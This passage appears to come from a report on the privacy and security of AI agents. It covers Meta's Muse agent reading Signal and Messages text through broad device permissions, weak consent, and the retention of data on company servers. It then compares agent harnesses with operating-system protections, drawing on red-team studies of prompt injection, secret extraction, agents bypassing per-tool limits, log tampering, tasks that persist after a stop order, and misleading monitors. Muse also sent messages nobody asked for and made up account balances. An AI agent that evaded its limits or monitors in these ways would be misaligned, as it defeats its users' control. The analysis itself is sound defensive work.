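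Another developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded what happens when someone first runs Muse. An app can open the settings page for Full Disk Access, but only the user can turn the permission on. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the Messages database, as Aten claimed, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing. In a follow-up article, Aten seemed to suggest he had turned Full Disk Access on and later off. Aten also wrote that he had declined to connect Messages but later found the connection enabled. Heer notes that if Muse could still read messages with Full Disk Access off, macOS may have a security flaw.

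The developers' tests are strong evidence about the database, but they did not establish what happened with the connector. The connector setting belongs to Meta's own app, so Singleton's assurance about bugs is less convincing there. Outsiders cannot tell whether a fault in Muse enabled a connector that Aten had declined, or whether Aten enabled it himself and forgot.

### The Reuters investigation

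Many of the later complaints came from Meta's own staff. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters article published in November, reported on more than two dozen internal posts about things Muse had done without being asked. By then people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times.

One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and said she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague who had been similarly surprised replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

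Constantin (2026) reports in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that Reuters, working with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, tried to reproduce this by asking Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications. On a Mac, it combined the accessibility permission with screenshots. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

Muse read text that the device had already decrypted for the recipient, as Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) explains. It did not break Signal's encryption in any of these tests. Signal users can close the Android route by hiding message text in notifications, though they lose useful previews. The iPhone result applies to the setup tested, and later versions might not block such requests.

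Both successful routes bypassed Meta's connectors. A user who checked Muse's list of connected apps would not have found Signal on it, and would have had little reason to think that Muse could read it.

Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In a fuller reply, reported in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), the company said that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this on a settings page. Meta added that its employees use different versions of Muse than the public does.

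The employee who found the permission on by default seems to contradict Meta's account of Android. Both could be right if Muse's setup leads people through Android's approval screen and Muse then uses the permission for every app unless they change that. In that case, people would have opted in without choosing to share their Signal messages.

The Mac test also complicates the dispute over Aten. Stone's two settings may well control access to the Messages database, but a program that can capture the screen can read an open conversation without the database. Aten's notification alone therefore doesn't prove that he granted Full Disk Access, though nobody has shown that Muse read his messages by capturing the screen.

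### Permission without consent

An operating system can check whether a user has granted a permission, but not whether the user understood the request or expected what followed. The European Union's data protection law sets a higher standard, requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Those requirements are useful for examining the Muse cases, whether or not the law applied.

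Notification access is a broad permission. A user might grant it so that a smartwatch can show incoming calls or an agent can mention a delayed flight, but in both cases Android also gives the program the text of private messages. The Meta employee apparently agreed to something during setup, but did not knowingly agree to let Muse follow her conversation with her sister.

Full Disk Access has similar problems. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) writes as the developer of a spam filter that needs the permission to read mail. The filter doesn't need the user's text messages or browsing history, but it gets access to them too because Apple offers no narrower permission. Users have to grant all of this access or do without some of the filter's features, so their choice is not very free.

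They may not be well informed either. When an app wants a user's contacts, macOS displays a standard prompt that includes the app's reason. For Full Disk Access, each app writes its own instructions, so the user mostly reads an explanation from the company that wants the data. Tsai doubts that most users understand the permission, and notes that they cannot see what an app did with it. He thinks Aten either forgot that he had granted it or did not understand what he was doing.

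Even so, many people who install Muse probably want it to read some of their private data. Tsai also says that a user may choose Muse because it can do more than Siri. Someone who had asked for help with unanswered messages might have welcomed the reminder about a sister's text. Only the request would have differed from the employee's case, since the permission and the data would have been the same.

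Companies sometimes treat agreement to a broad warning as agreement to a particular use. Phia, a shopping agent that runs as a browser extension, used to log the contents of web pages its users visited. Fortune (2025) reported that when challenged, the company replied that Chrome users had clicked OK on a pop-up describing what the tool could read. Phia said it logged the pages anonymously to recognise shopping sites, never stored the data, and now logs only addresses. Chrome shows a similar warning for many extensions that work across websites, and users cannot tell from it whether an extension will look for a price or record the whole page.

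### How people answer permission requests

Research on phones found that people pay little attention to permission requests. Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

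At the time, Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation. It now asks for sensitive permissions when an app needs them, which gives people more context, so the 2012 figures probably overstate the problem with well-timed prompts today. The figures are more relevant to an agent that collects broad permissions during setup, before the user has seen what it does with them.

People also object to some of what apps do with permissions they have already granted. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used protected data and then interviewed the owners. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. The study was small, but it measured the difference between what people had allowed and what they expected, which is close to the Meta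 employee's complaint.

Many agents ask for consent again before particular actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent approved 93% of these prompts. Many approvals may have been sensible, since most commands in a programming task are harmless. The same approval rate could result from very different levels of care. Users could have refused 7% of prompts at random, which would stop only about 7% of harmful actions, or their refusals could have included every harmful action. To learn how often users catch harmful actions, researchers would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many people approved them.

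Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that people often stop reviewing actions individually. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so at least some of them were supervising it instead of approving each action. Both studies cover people who write software. Someone who uses an agent to plan a holiday may find it much harder to judge whether a command is safe to run.

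These habits contrast with the Australian survey, in which half of adults would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking first. People may want to be asked in principle but still tire of being asked repeatedly, so it is doubtful that asking more often would help. The journalist Ben Lovejoy, whom Tsai quotes, thought Apple was wrong to make Mac users reconfirm screen recording permission every week and should not do the same with Full Disk Access.

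Better prompts would be less frequent and more specific. Most people can answer a prompt like "Muse wants to read your conversation with your sister to remind you about replies." But for an errand like Green's dinner for six, the agent would have to ask about each conversation it searched or ask for all of them at once, and asking for all of them would bring back the original problem.

### The people who were never asked

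The employee's sister had no part in setting up Muse. Even if the employee had carefully read and agreed to every screen, her sister's message would still have reached an agent her sister had not chosen.

OpenAI raised the same problem in August 2026 with a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarise, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app. Fortune (2026) reported that the person who installs it has to approve the access, but nobody else in the conversations does. One person's decision can make years of conversations searchable. Security expert Paul Walsh told Fortune that the plug-in can work like spyware for people who depend on private communication. OpenAI replied that the plug-in reads messages only when the user explicitly asks and doesn't automatically upload or index the message history.

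In October, Apple made the same criticism of other companies' apps when it announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access. According to *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026), Apple warned that such access can compromise the privacy of "the people users are communicating with". Heer replies that Apple's own iCloud has a similar weakness. By default, device backups include Messages conversations in a form that Apple can decrypt. A user can turn on stronger encryption, but the messages remain exposed if the other person hasn't done the same.

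An agent may read a conversation in passing, on behalf of a friend who would never knowingly share it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* treats the risk that a recipient will expose messages as a problem of human trust more than technology, because a contact could just as easily take screenshots and store them on any cloud service. This is right about deliberate betrayal, but a person usually takes a screenshot for a reason, and the sender can judge whether a friend is likely to do so.

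The exposure also grows with the size of the conversation. If one person in twenty connects an agent to their messages, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one other member has connected one is 5% in a conversation with one friend, 37% in a group with nine others and 77% in a group with 29 others. Friends tend to adopt the same products, so in practice some groups would have several agents and others none.

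Senders have few defences. They can ask their friends not to connect agents, or save sensitive matters for a phone call. Disappearing messages limit what an agent can find later, but they don't remove a summary it has already made. Signal's screenshot blocking protects the sender only while the recipient leaves it on. Signal warns that turning it off may "expose your (and your contacts') Signal content" to AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots on iOS 27 and Android* (2026).

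A messaging app could notify everyone in a chat when a member has connected an agent, much as video-call services announce a recording, so that people could object or leave. But this would work only for agents that the app can detect, and an agent that reads the screen may look like a screen reader. The notice would also reveal that the member uses an agent, which they might do because of a disability.

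### Where the text goes next

Once a message reaches the company's server, the company may keep the text in a log or use it to train later models, and the agent may save a fact from it to memory. Deleting the message, or turning off the permission that exposed it, does not necessarily delete these copies.

Training is the hardest of these uses to reverse. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early language model, some of which contained people's names and phone numbers. Developers now try to remove personal details and repeated passages before training, but a company cannot delete one conversation from a trained model the way it can delete a row from a database.

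Terms for keeping and using data differ considerably between products. Meta can by default use the queries people send to its models through Muse, but users can turn this off, according to Axios. OpenAI said its plug-in stores the content of Apple messages on the user's computer, not on the company's servers, although users can choose to save conversations to the cloud. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations with Claude for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and otherwise applies a 30-day retention period. It may keep conversations that its safety systems flag for up to two years.

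OpenAI's terms for the plug-in appear the most protective of the three, but they concern storage. Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that OpenAI still processes the conversation when someone uses the plug-in with ChatGPT. Saying that a plug-in "runs locally" can therefore mislead people into thinking that no text leaves the computer.

Anthropic's change also shows how much the design of a request can affect what people agree to. Anthropic showed existing users a window with a prominent button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch for training, which was on by default. People who clicked the button without noticing the switch agreed to training and to the longer retention period.

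Companies cannot always keep their promises to delete data, because a court can order them to preserve it. They can reduce this risk by not storing the data in the first place. In May 2025 a US court told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new conversations after that September.

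Messages can also reach the wrong person. In November a Meta employee who usually received messages from Muse about fishing weather and tides was unexpectedly sent balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab, which he feared belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed. One was offered help with a coffee table and said the exchange was "not my conversation".

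Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up. A member of its Superintelligence team gave the plausible explanation that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to make something up when there was nothing to report. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. The precise figures are weak evidence of a leak, because a language model can easily make up two banks and two amounts. Comparing them with real accounts would provide much better evidence, but outsiders cannot do that.

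An invented balance doesn't expose anyone's savings, though it can still frighten the person who sees it. Other products have actually shown users each other's data. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The bug was in ordinary data storage software, so a better language model would not have prevented it.

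An attacker may also redirect data on its way to the company. Patrick Wardle, who researches Mac security, found that another program on a user's Mac could change a hidden setting that controls which server transcribes dictation for Muse, according to a Malwarebytes article quoted by Tsai. The attacker could then collect the user's spoken requests and a token for the user's Muse account. The attack required a malicious program or command already on the Mac, but it would add access to whatever the Muse account could reach. The user had agreed to send recordings to Meta, and nothing on the screen would have shown that they were going elsewhere.

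### Processing on the device

The simplest way to keep text from a company is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The company then has nothing to log, train on or show to another customer, and the user doesn't need to trust its retention terms. A local model is usually less capable, because a phone has much less memory and computing power than a data centre. Products that handle simple requests locally may still send harder ones to a server, and users cannot always tell which requests leave the device.

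Local processing also protects data only while the agent is reading it. An agent that finds the dinner guests' allergies on the phone still has to search for a restaurant, and its query may include those allergies. A planted instruction can make a local agent email a file, just as it can with a remote agent. And an agent the sister did not choose can still read her message, though no company receives it.

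### Servers that outsiders can check

Users of ordinary cloud services rely on the provider's promise not to look at their data. Apple's design for Private Cloud Compute, published in 2024, lets the user's device check part of that promise before it sends any data.

Each server has a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, which changes if anyone alters the software. Apple lists the fingerprints of approved versions in a public log. The user's device checks the server's fingerprint against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running approved software can read it. A server is supposed to delete the request after answering it. The software has no remote login for Apple's staff and no general-purpose logging. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address.

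Apple also publishes the software itself, so outside researchers can look for code that copies requests. If Apple secretly installed such code, the software's fingerprint would no longer match any in the log, and devices would refuse to connect. Apple could add the new fingerprint to the log, but then researchers might discover the code. A government that ordered Apple to copy requests would face the same difficulty.

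The protection depends on researchers examining the software and on hardware that Apple designs. An undiscovered bug can also defeat it. Whittaker's objection that the provider still sets the limits of the guarantee is fair, since Apple chooses which requests go to these servers. But a promise is considerably better when outsiders can test it. Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests Apple's version to people who want AI help with messages without involving OpenAI.

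Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It also isolates requests in protected hardware and has devices verify the servers before connecting. Google first used it for suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel 10 phones, so it may not cover everything that Gemini does. The security firm NCC Group examined the system for Google and found that the timing of traffic through a relay could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

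Neither system protects what the agent sends elsewhere after the answer comes back, so Green's objection to Apple's servers applies to Google's as well.

### Encrypting what stays on the device

Text that never leaves the computer still needs protection, particularly if an agent or operating system gathers it into an archive. When Microsoft announced Recall, its searchable archive of screenshots, in May 2024, it stressed that the data would stay on the device. Security researchers soon found that Recall kept the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database, which other programs running under the user's account could read. Alexander Hagenah published a tool, TotalRecall, that copied the database.

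Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the feature. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts the screenshots with keys protected by the computer's security chip, and decrypts them in a part of memory isolated from the rest of Windows. Users must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, before opening the archive. Microsoft also added a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, and let people remove Recall.

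These changes make a stolen laptop or a quick copy of the database much less useful to a thief. The filter is less dependable. When Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, Recall saved a card number typed into a text file and a Social Security number entered in a loan form. A filter can detect a payment page more easily than a secret in an unexpected place.

Recall also has to decrypt the archive when the user wants to see it. In 2026 Hagenah released a second tool, which waits for the user to unlock Recall and then takes the decrypted data from the ordinary program that displays it. Microsoft replied that this did not cross a security boundary, because programs running under the same account can generally reach each other's data. An agent that answered questions from such an archive would also need the decrypted text, so anyone who hijacked the agent could ask for it without breaking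 the encryption.

Recall's redesign gave the computer's owner a real choice, but it gave none to the people whose messages appear in the screenshots. Those people depend on measures such as Signal's screenshot blocking. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* (Starks, 2026) reports that Signal first used this blocking against Microsoft in 2025.

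## Which operating-system protections agents have and which they lack

Security engineers who think agents pose familiar risks expect older remedies to work for them too. Operating systems are a good test of this, because their designers have spent about five decades learning to run programs they don't trust. In 2026 two research groups compared agents with operating systems in detail, and both found that many known protections would help but that current agents have only some of them.

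### 116 mechanisms

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. They argue that such an agent already does much of an operating system's work. It shares files, programs and network connections among several jobs, controls each job's access to them, and keeps notes from one session to the next.

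| Result | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 | Reading files |
| Weakened | 26 | A folder limit that applies to one tool but not to terminal commands |
| Changed | 14 | An activity log that the agent can rewrite |
| Missing | 65 | A limit on the memory a task may use |

Agents gained their functions within about three years, and the protections lagged behind. Li and colleagues say this happened because agent developers treated the model as a cooperative part of the system, whereas operating-system designers assume that a running program may be hostile.

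Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, normally reserved for the kernel. Like Whittaker's "root permission", the title overstates what an agent can do, since an agent running under one person's account can't open another person's private files. But Li and colleagues are mainly describing the inside of the agent, which has only one level of privilege. The user's request, a web page and a downloaded add-on all reach the same model, and any of them can lead to an action with the user's full authority.

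The figure of 65 is also easy to misread because it counts what is missing inside the agent, while the computer underneath keeps its own protections. For example, none of the agents limits the memory of a single task, but the operating system can limit the memory of the whole agent. Some missing mechanisms, such as a debugger, matter little for privacy. The researchers also reached 84 of their verdicts by analysing documentation and design rather than testing, and they left out agents that operate a browser or a screen.

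Only four of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact are protections, and all four work at the boundary between the agent and the computer. One of them, the sandbox, can block an agent's access to the user's photos, but it doesn't separate a stranger's email from the user's request inside the agent.

Li and colleagues then tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The results matched the analysis for 16, refined it for seven and changed the verdict for two from missing to weakened. In general, limits applied to individual tools, so an agent could often use one tool to do what another had blocked. Agents trusted their own saved records, and helper agents received all the permissions of the agent that started them. Background tasks sometimes kept running after an agent was told to stop them.

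The model often made up for a missing check. In one test, most of the tools would have let the agent overwrite a change that something else had just made to a file, but the model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs. This supports the developers' confidence in their models, but the model's behavior protects users only as long as it stays the same.

### Five problems without a ready-made defence

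Li and colleagues consider several well-known attacks on agents to be old attacks with new names. They compare prompt injection to earlier attacks in which an outsider takes control of what a program does next, and planting false notes in an agent's memory to tampering with any unprotected store of data. But they also list five problems for which no operating-system defence carries over to agents, because each defence relies on something agents lack. These five are the most likely to be new risks.

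Agents often lack a protected activity log. On an ordinary computer, the kernel can keep a log of what programs do that those programs cannot alter. An agent writes its own transcript, often to files that its tools can change, so a hijacked agent could edit the evidence of what it did. None of the agents in METR's catalogue of incidents effectively erased evidence from the logs, so few agents seem to have exploited this weakness so far.

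Saved sessions have a related weakness. When an agent resumes a session, it loads the old transcript without checking who wrote it. Someone who can edit that file can add an instruction that the model will treat as the user's own. An attacker needs access to the user's files first, so this mostly helps someone who has already broken in to extend the attack.

Agents also have no clock they can rely on. Ordinary programs cannot change the time an operating system keeps, but a model learns the date from text. If a user asks an agent to publish an announcement on Friday, a false date could make it publish on Wednesday. In the experiments, agents ignored a false date in a note in all 30 runs because they checked the computer's clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

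Error messages are a fourth problem. When something fails, an ordinary program receives an error code, whereas a model receives text and generates its next action from it. A malicious website could write an error message that instructs the agent to upload a file before trying again.

The last problem is cost. An operating system can cap the processor time or memory a program uses, but an agent also uses tokens, which cost money. An attacker who keeps the agent busy, or a task stuck in a loop, can run up a bill.

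Engineers know how to add most of the missing protections. A separate program could keep a log that the agent cannot write to. The harness could check saved sessions for changes and could itself provide the time. A spending cap could stop a task before it became expensive. Cloud computing customers have had to guard against runaway bills for years.

Error messages are a harder problem because, although a harness could turn common errors into codes, an agent that is supposed to recover from unexpected failures has to read the explanation. That exposes it to prompt injection, which has no complete fix for the reasons David C gave. The other four problems mostly require work that developers have not yet done, so the five together are weaker evidence of new risks than they first appear.

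### The model as an untrusted user

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user of a computer and the harness to the kernel. A good operating system does not depend on its users' judgement. An office worker who falls for a phishing email may lose their own files, but the system should still block access to a colleague's. Pirch and colleagues want harnesses to meet the same standard, so they assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output and ask what the harness would still prevent.

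Some researchers conclude that sandboxes and network filters carry over to agents directly, while other protections need adapting. Operating systems give each program its own private memory, but an agent's tools all put their results into the same context, so the output of a weather tool can affect how the agent uses its email tool. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, could instead give each tool only the data it needs. Processors can also mark part of the memory as data and refuse to run it as code, but there is not yet a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in text it should treat only as data.

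The researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three alternative agents, though some attacks did not apply to every agent. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks | Successful attacks in the sandboxing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as the main goal | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
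| Nanobot | Very little code, tested with its sandbox on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

The last column covers attempts to change an agent's program or settings, or to extract its secrets and standing instructions. The sandboxes stopped nearly all of these. Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's low total partly to its focus on security, but the same number of attacks succeeded against Nanobot, even though three more applied to it. Nanobot's developers leave its sandbox off by default so that it also runs on Windows and macOS. Someone who installed it without reading the instructions would not have had this protection. NemoClaw's container protected the computer fairly well but left most of OpenClaw's internal weaknesses in place.

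Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person obtained a secret that another user had told the agent. In the other, the agent sent a message to someone it had no reason to contact.

In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was another person who could send the agent messages, so these results matter more for an agent that a family or team shares than for one that answers only its owner. The agents have also changed since the spring 2026 test.

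A more careful model made a large difference for OpenClaw, which had few other protections. Most tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, the number that worked fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on many of the attacks, but the OpenClaw results suggest that it mattered more than that. The researchers did little to adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a patient attacker might have done better.

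### The reference monitor

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for a trustworthy reference monitor, a check outside a program that controls what the program can access. Every access must go through the monitor, the program must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

Suppose a user tells the agent in the concert errand to message nobody except two friends, and the harness adds this rule to the model's standing instructions. Li and colleagues argue that such a rule meets none of Anderson's requirements. The model can bypass it by failing to follow it. The rule can also be tampered with, because it reaches the model together with the web pages the agent reads, and text on one of those pages can override it. Nobody can verify the rule either, because its effect depends on a neural network whose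 behaviour nobody can fully predict. Li and colleagues judge that the training behind OpenAI's instruction hierarchy partly meets the first requirement.

The harness could enforce the same rule by keeping a list of two permitted recipients and blocking anything sent to anyone else. Even if the model were completely fooled, the message would not go out. People could also check the list and the few lines of code that enforce it.

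Such a check still has to cover every way the agent could perform the action. If the harness checks recipients in its messaging tool but lets the agent run terminal commands, the agent may be able to send the message with a command instead. This was the most common kind of gap in Li and colleagues' experiments, and it resembles the case where agents barred from using git reached the same functions through Python. An operating system avoids the problem by checking in the kernel, which every program has to go through to open a file or a network connection.

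Some developers use a second model to approve or refuse the agent's actions, as Anthropic does in its Chrome extension. Li and colleagues tested two such monitors, in Claude Code and Codex. Both blocked the action whenever the monitoring model failed to give a usable answer, which is the safe default. They also approved 44 of the 45 harmless actions that reached them. But the monitors read text that the agent controls, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent may be able to mislead the monitor too. The researchers did not test this, so their results provide little evidence of how often it would work.

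### Confining an agent step by step

Suppose a freelancer wants an agent to enter a year of receipts in a spreadsheet and email it to an accountant. The receipts are PDFs from dozens of shops, and any receipt could contain instructions planted for the agent. If the agent runs under the freelancer's own account, it can also read client contracts, family photos and saved passwords.

The simplest precaution is to give the agent its own account on the computer, since desktop operating systems already keep users apart. The new account starts with an empty home folder and a browser that isn't logged in to anything, and the freelancer copies the receipts into a folder the agent can open. This also makes the records clearer, because files the agent creates belong to its own account, whereas an agent working under the freelancer's account leaves the same traces as the freelancer. However, the agent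 cannot use the freelancer's open programs or existing logins, so a separate account suits jobs with a clear set of files better than a general assistant.

A sandbox can then restrict what the agent does inside that account. For this job, it could make the receipts read-only, let the agent write to one output folder, and block every network address except those the agent needs to reach its model. The freelancer needs both file and network limits, because file limits alone wouldn't stop the agent from uploading the receipts, and network limits alone wouldn't stop it from deleting them. The limits should apply to the agent and every program it starts, since restricting one tool doesn't restrict the others.

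Pirch and colleagues found that minor mistakes let them change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions, despite the sandboxes. They argue that agents should be secure by default, because ordinary users cannot be expected to know which settings to change.

#### Access for one task at a time

A further step is to apply least privilege to each task. Measurements in *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) suggest that most tasks need very little access. An ordinary Linux computer offered over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as opening a file. In a set of desktop tasks that included browsing and programming, an agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny share of the files. People who did the same tasks by hand also used only a small part of what was available.

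These figures are good evidence that agents usually have far more access than they use. They are less useful for estimating how much limiting access would reduce the danger, because files differ in sensitivity. Many of the 100,000 files presumably belong to the system and contain nothing private, while a single file of login keys could open all of the freelancer's accounts.

Somebody also has to work out what access each task needs. Huang and colleagues record which files, system calls and devices an application uses while a person operates it, and limit an agent to those. Because they make the recording beforehand, a hijacked agent cannot influence its own limits. The method works less well when an agent does the job differently from a person, for example by writing a script. Tasks such as installing software or changing system settings need such irregular access that the researchers would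 handle them under a separate policy.

Their system, TClone, also gives the agent a copy of the whole workspace, including open windows and running programs. The user can keep the result or discard it, which would have suited Craig's repair job. Copying a workspace is normally slow, but TClone speeds it up by sharing unchanged data between the copies. Agents finished tasks up to 1.9 times as fast as with ordinary virtual machines. TClone is a research system that relies on a modified Linux kernel, and it cannot undo an email or payment that has already been sent.

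#### Passwords and keys

The agent still has to email the spreadsheet. If it has the password for the freelancer's mailbox, an attacker who hijacks the agent can steal the password and use it for months. It is safer to keep the password in a separate program that takes the agent's message, checks the recipient, logs in and sends it. For the receipts job, that program could accept only the accountant as a recipient.

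Many agents store secrets less carefully. Programmers often put access keys in environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. Li and colleagues found that under all three agents they tested, a process could read the variables of other programs running under the same account. Pirch and colleagues hid a secret in the user's home folder and asked four agents for it. Only OpenClaw handed it over. The other three were running with some form of sandbox.

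Keeping the password away from the agent prevents theft of the password but not misuse of the account. A hijacked agent can still have the other program send something harmful to the accountant. But the misuse ends when the task ends, and the freelancer doesn't have to change any passwords.

### What Windows and macOS now offer

Few people will set up these protections by hand, so much of their safety depends on what operating systems provide. Microsoft began testing agent accounts in Windows 11 in late 2025. Each agent gets its own account and works in a separate desktop session, which Microsoft calls an agent workspace, while the user keeps working in the main one. The agent can ask for access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads. The feature was off by default at launch, and an administrator has to turn it on. Microsoft warned that text planted in a document or an app could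 still hijack the agent.

This design makes the first of the freelancer's precautions available to people who would never create a second account themselves. It protects less once the user gives the agent access to the Documents folder, where many people keep nearly all their files.

Apple has mostly added limits to its existing permissions. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes two changes in macOS 27, which Apple calls Golden Gate. Macs already protected the data folders of sandboxed apps. Apple extended this protection to some other apps it selected, including Firefox, whose profile folder holds browsing history and saved logins. An agent started in Terminal may therefore no longer be able to open that folder. Apple also moved the database that records a user's privacy permissions, so an app with Full Disk Access can no longer change it. This meets one of Anderson's requirements,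 since a program should not be able to edit the list of what it may do.

On 2 October 2026, after the complaints about Muse, Apple said it would tighten Full Disk Access. It said the permission exists to let backup apps work, and that some developers were using it in ways that put people at risk. In future, granting it would take "very explicit user action". Gruber thinks many Mac owners misjudge the permission because they are used to iPhones, where no permission lets another company's app read the user's mail or encrypted messages. In his view, they approve every request because they assume Apple would not let them allow anything really dangerous.

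#### The macOS 27.3 betas

The new controls, described in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button now lets them choose particular folders. To grant access to everything, they have to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter their password.

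Apple also split the permission that lets one app control others. In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Version 27.3 has separate permissions for assistive software and automation. With the automation permission, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and an indicator shows when one app is controlling another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). Several testers reported that they could not dismiss the indicator, and one called it annoying for apps that already had permission, such as window managers.

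In the first version of these controls, an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had chosen, so developers had to explain the settings themselves. Apple addressed part of this in December with a feature called Private Folders. It lets apps request specific sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompts show how many emails or messages the app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders*). People learn much more about what they are sharing from a prompt that mentions 40,000 messages than from the words "Full Disk Access".

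These improve least privilege, and the operating system enforces them whatever the model does. The freelancer could give an agent the receipts folder without exposing the mailbox. Tsai's spam filter could request access to mail without also getting access to text messages.

Several gaps remain. In the November version, Tsai found no way to grant read-only access, which would let an agent read files without being able to delete them. He still hears from customers whose Macs do not apply permissions correctly; for example, an app they added never appears in the list. Existing permissions stay in force, so an agent given Full Disk Access in September keeps it until its user revokes it. All of this was still in testing in early December.

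Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects experienced users to click through the new warnings and give Codex or Claude full access anyway. He thinks folder limits could make agents more popular with everyone else, since people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI could still try their agents on part of a Mac. If he is right, more people would use agents, but each agent would have less access. Apple's own Siri AI does not go through the same approval process, which some critics think is convenient for Apple.

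### Misuse of access the task needs

Confinement works best when a task needs little access. The receipts job needs one folder and one recipient, so an agent confined to those could not reach the client contracts even if it were completely hijacked. It could still enter the wrong totals or leave out half the receipts. The sandbox would also let it follow a planted instruction to change the bank details on an invoice it was preparing, because preparing the document is the agent's job.

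An assistant that manages someone's email is much harder to confine because it has to read messages from strangers, search old conversations and send replies. A sandbox can keep it away from photos and login keys, but not from the mailbox, which is probably an attacker's target anyway and contains bank statements, medical letters and links for resetting passwords.

Limits on where data may go have a similar weakness. An agent allowed to collect documents for its user from a file-sharing site may also be able to upload documents to an attacker's account there. Both connections go to the same permitted address, so the network filter allows both. Blocking the site would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from collecting the documents its user needs.

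In OpenAI's example of the overnight emails, the agent has permission to read the bank statements and to send messages. An operating system can check each permission separately, and both checks would pass. Ordinary file and network permissions do not record that the attachment is a bank statement or that a stranger asked for it, and stopping the theft would require tracking both facts.

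## Whether agents can be redesigned so that a hijack does little harm

Designers can assume that planted text will eventually fool the model and still limit what the attacker gains. The simplest way is to keep sensitive data away from any agent that reads strangers' text, or to give that agent no way to send data out. More ambitious designs also record where each piece of data came from.

### The lethal trifecta

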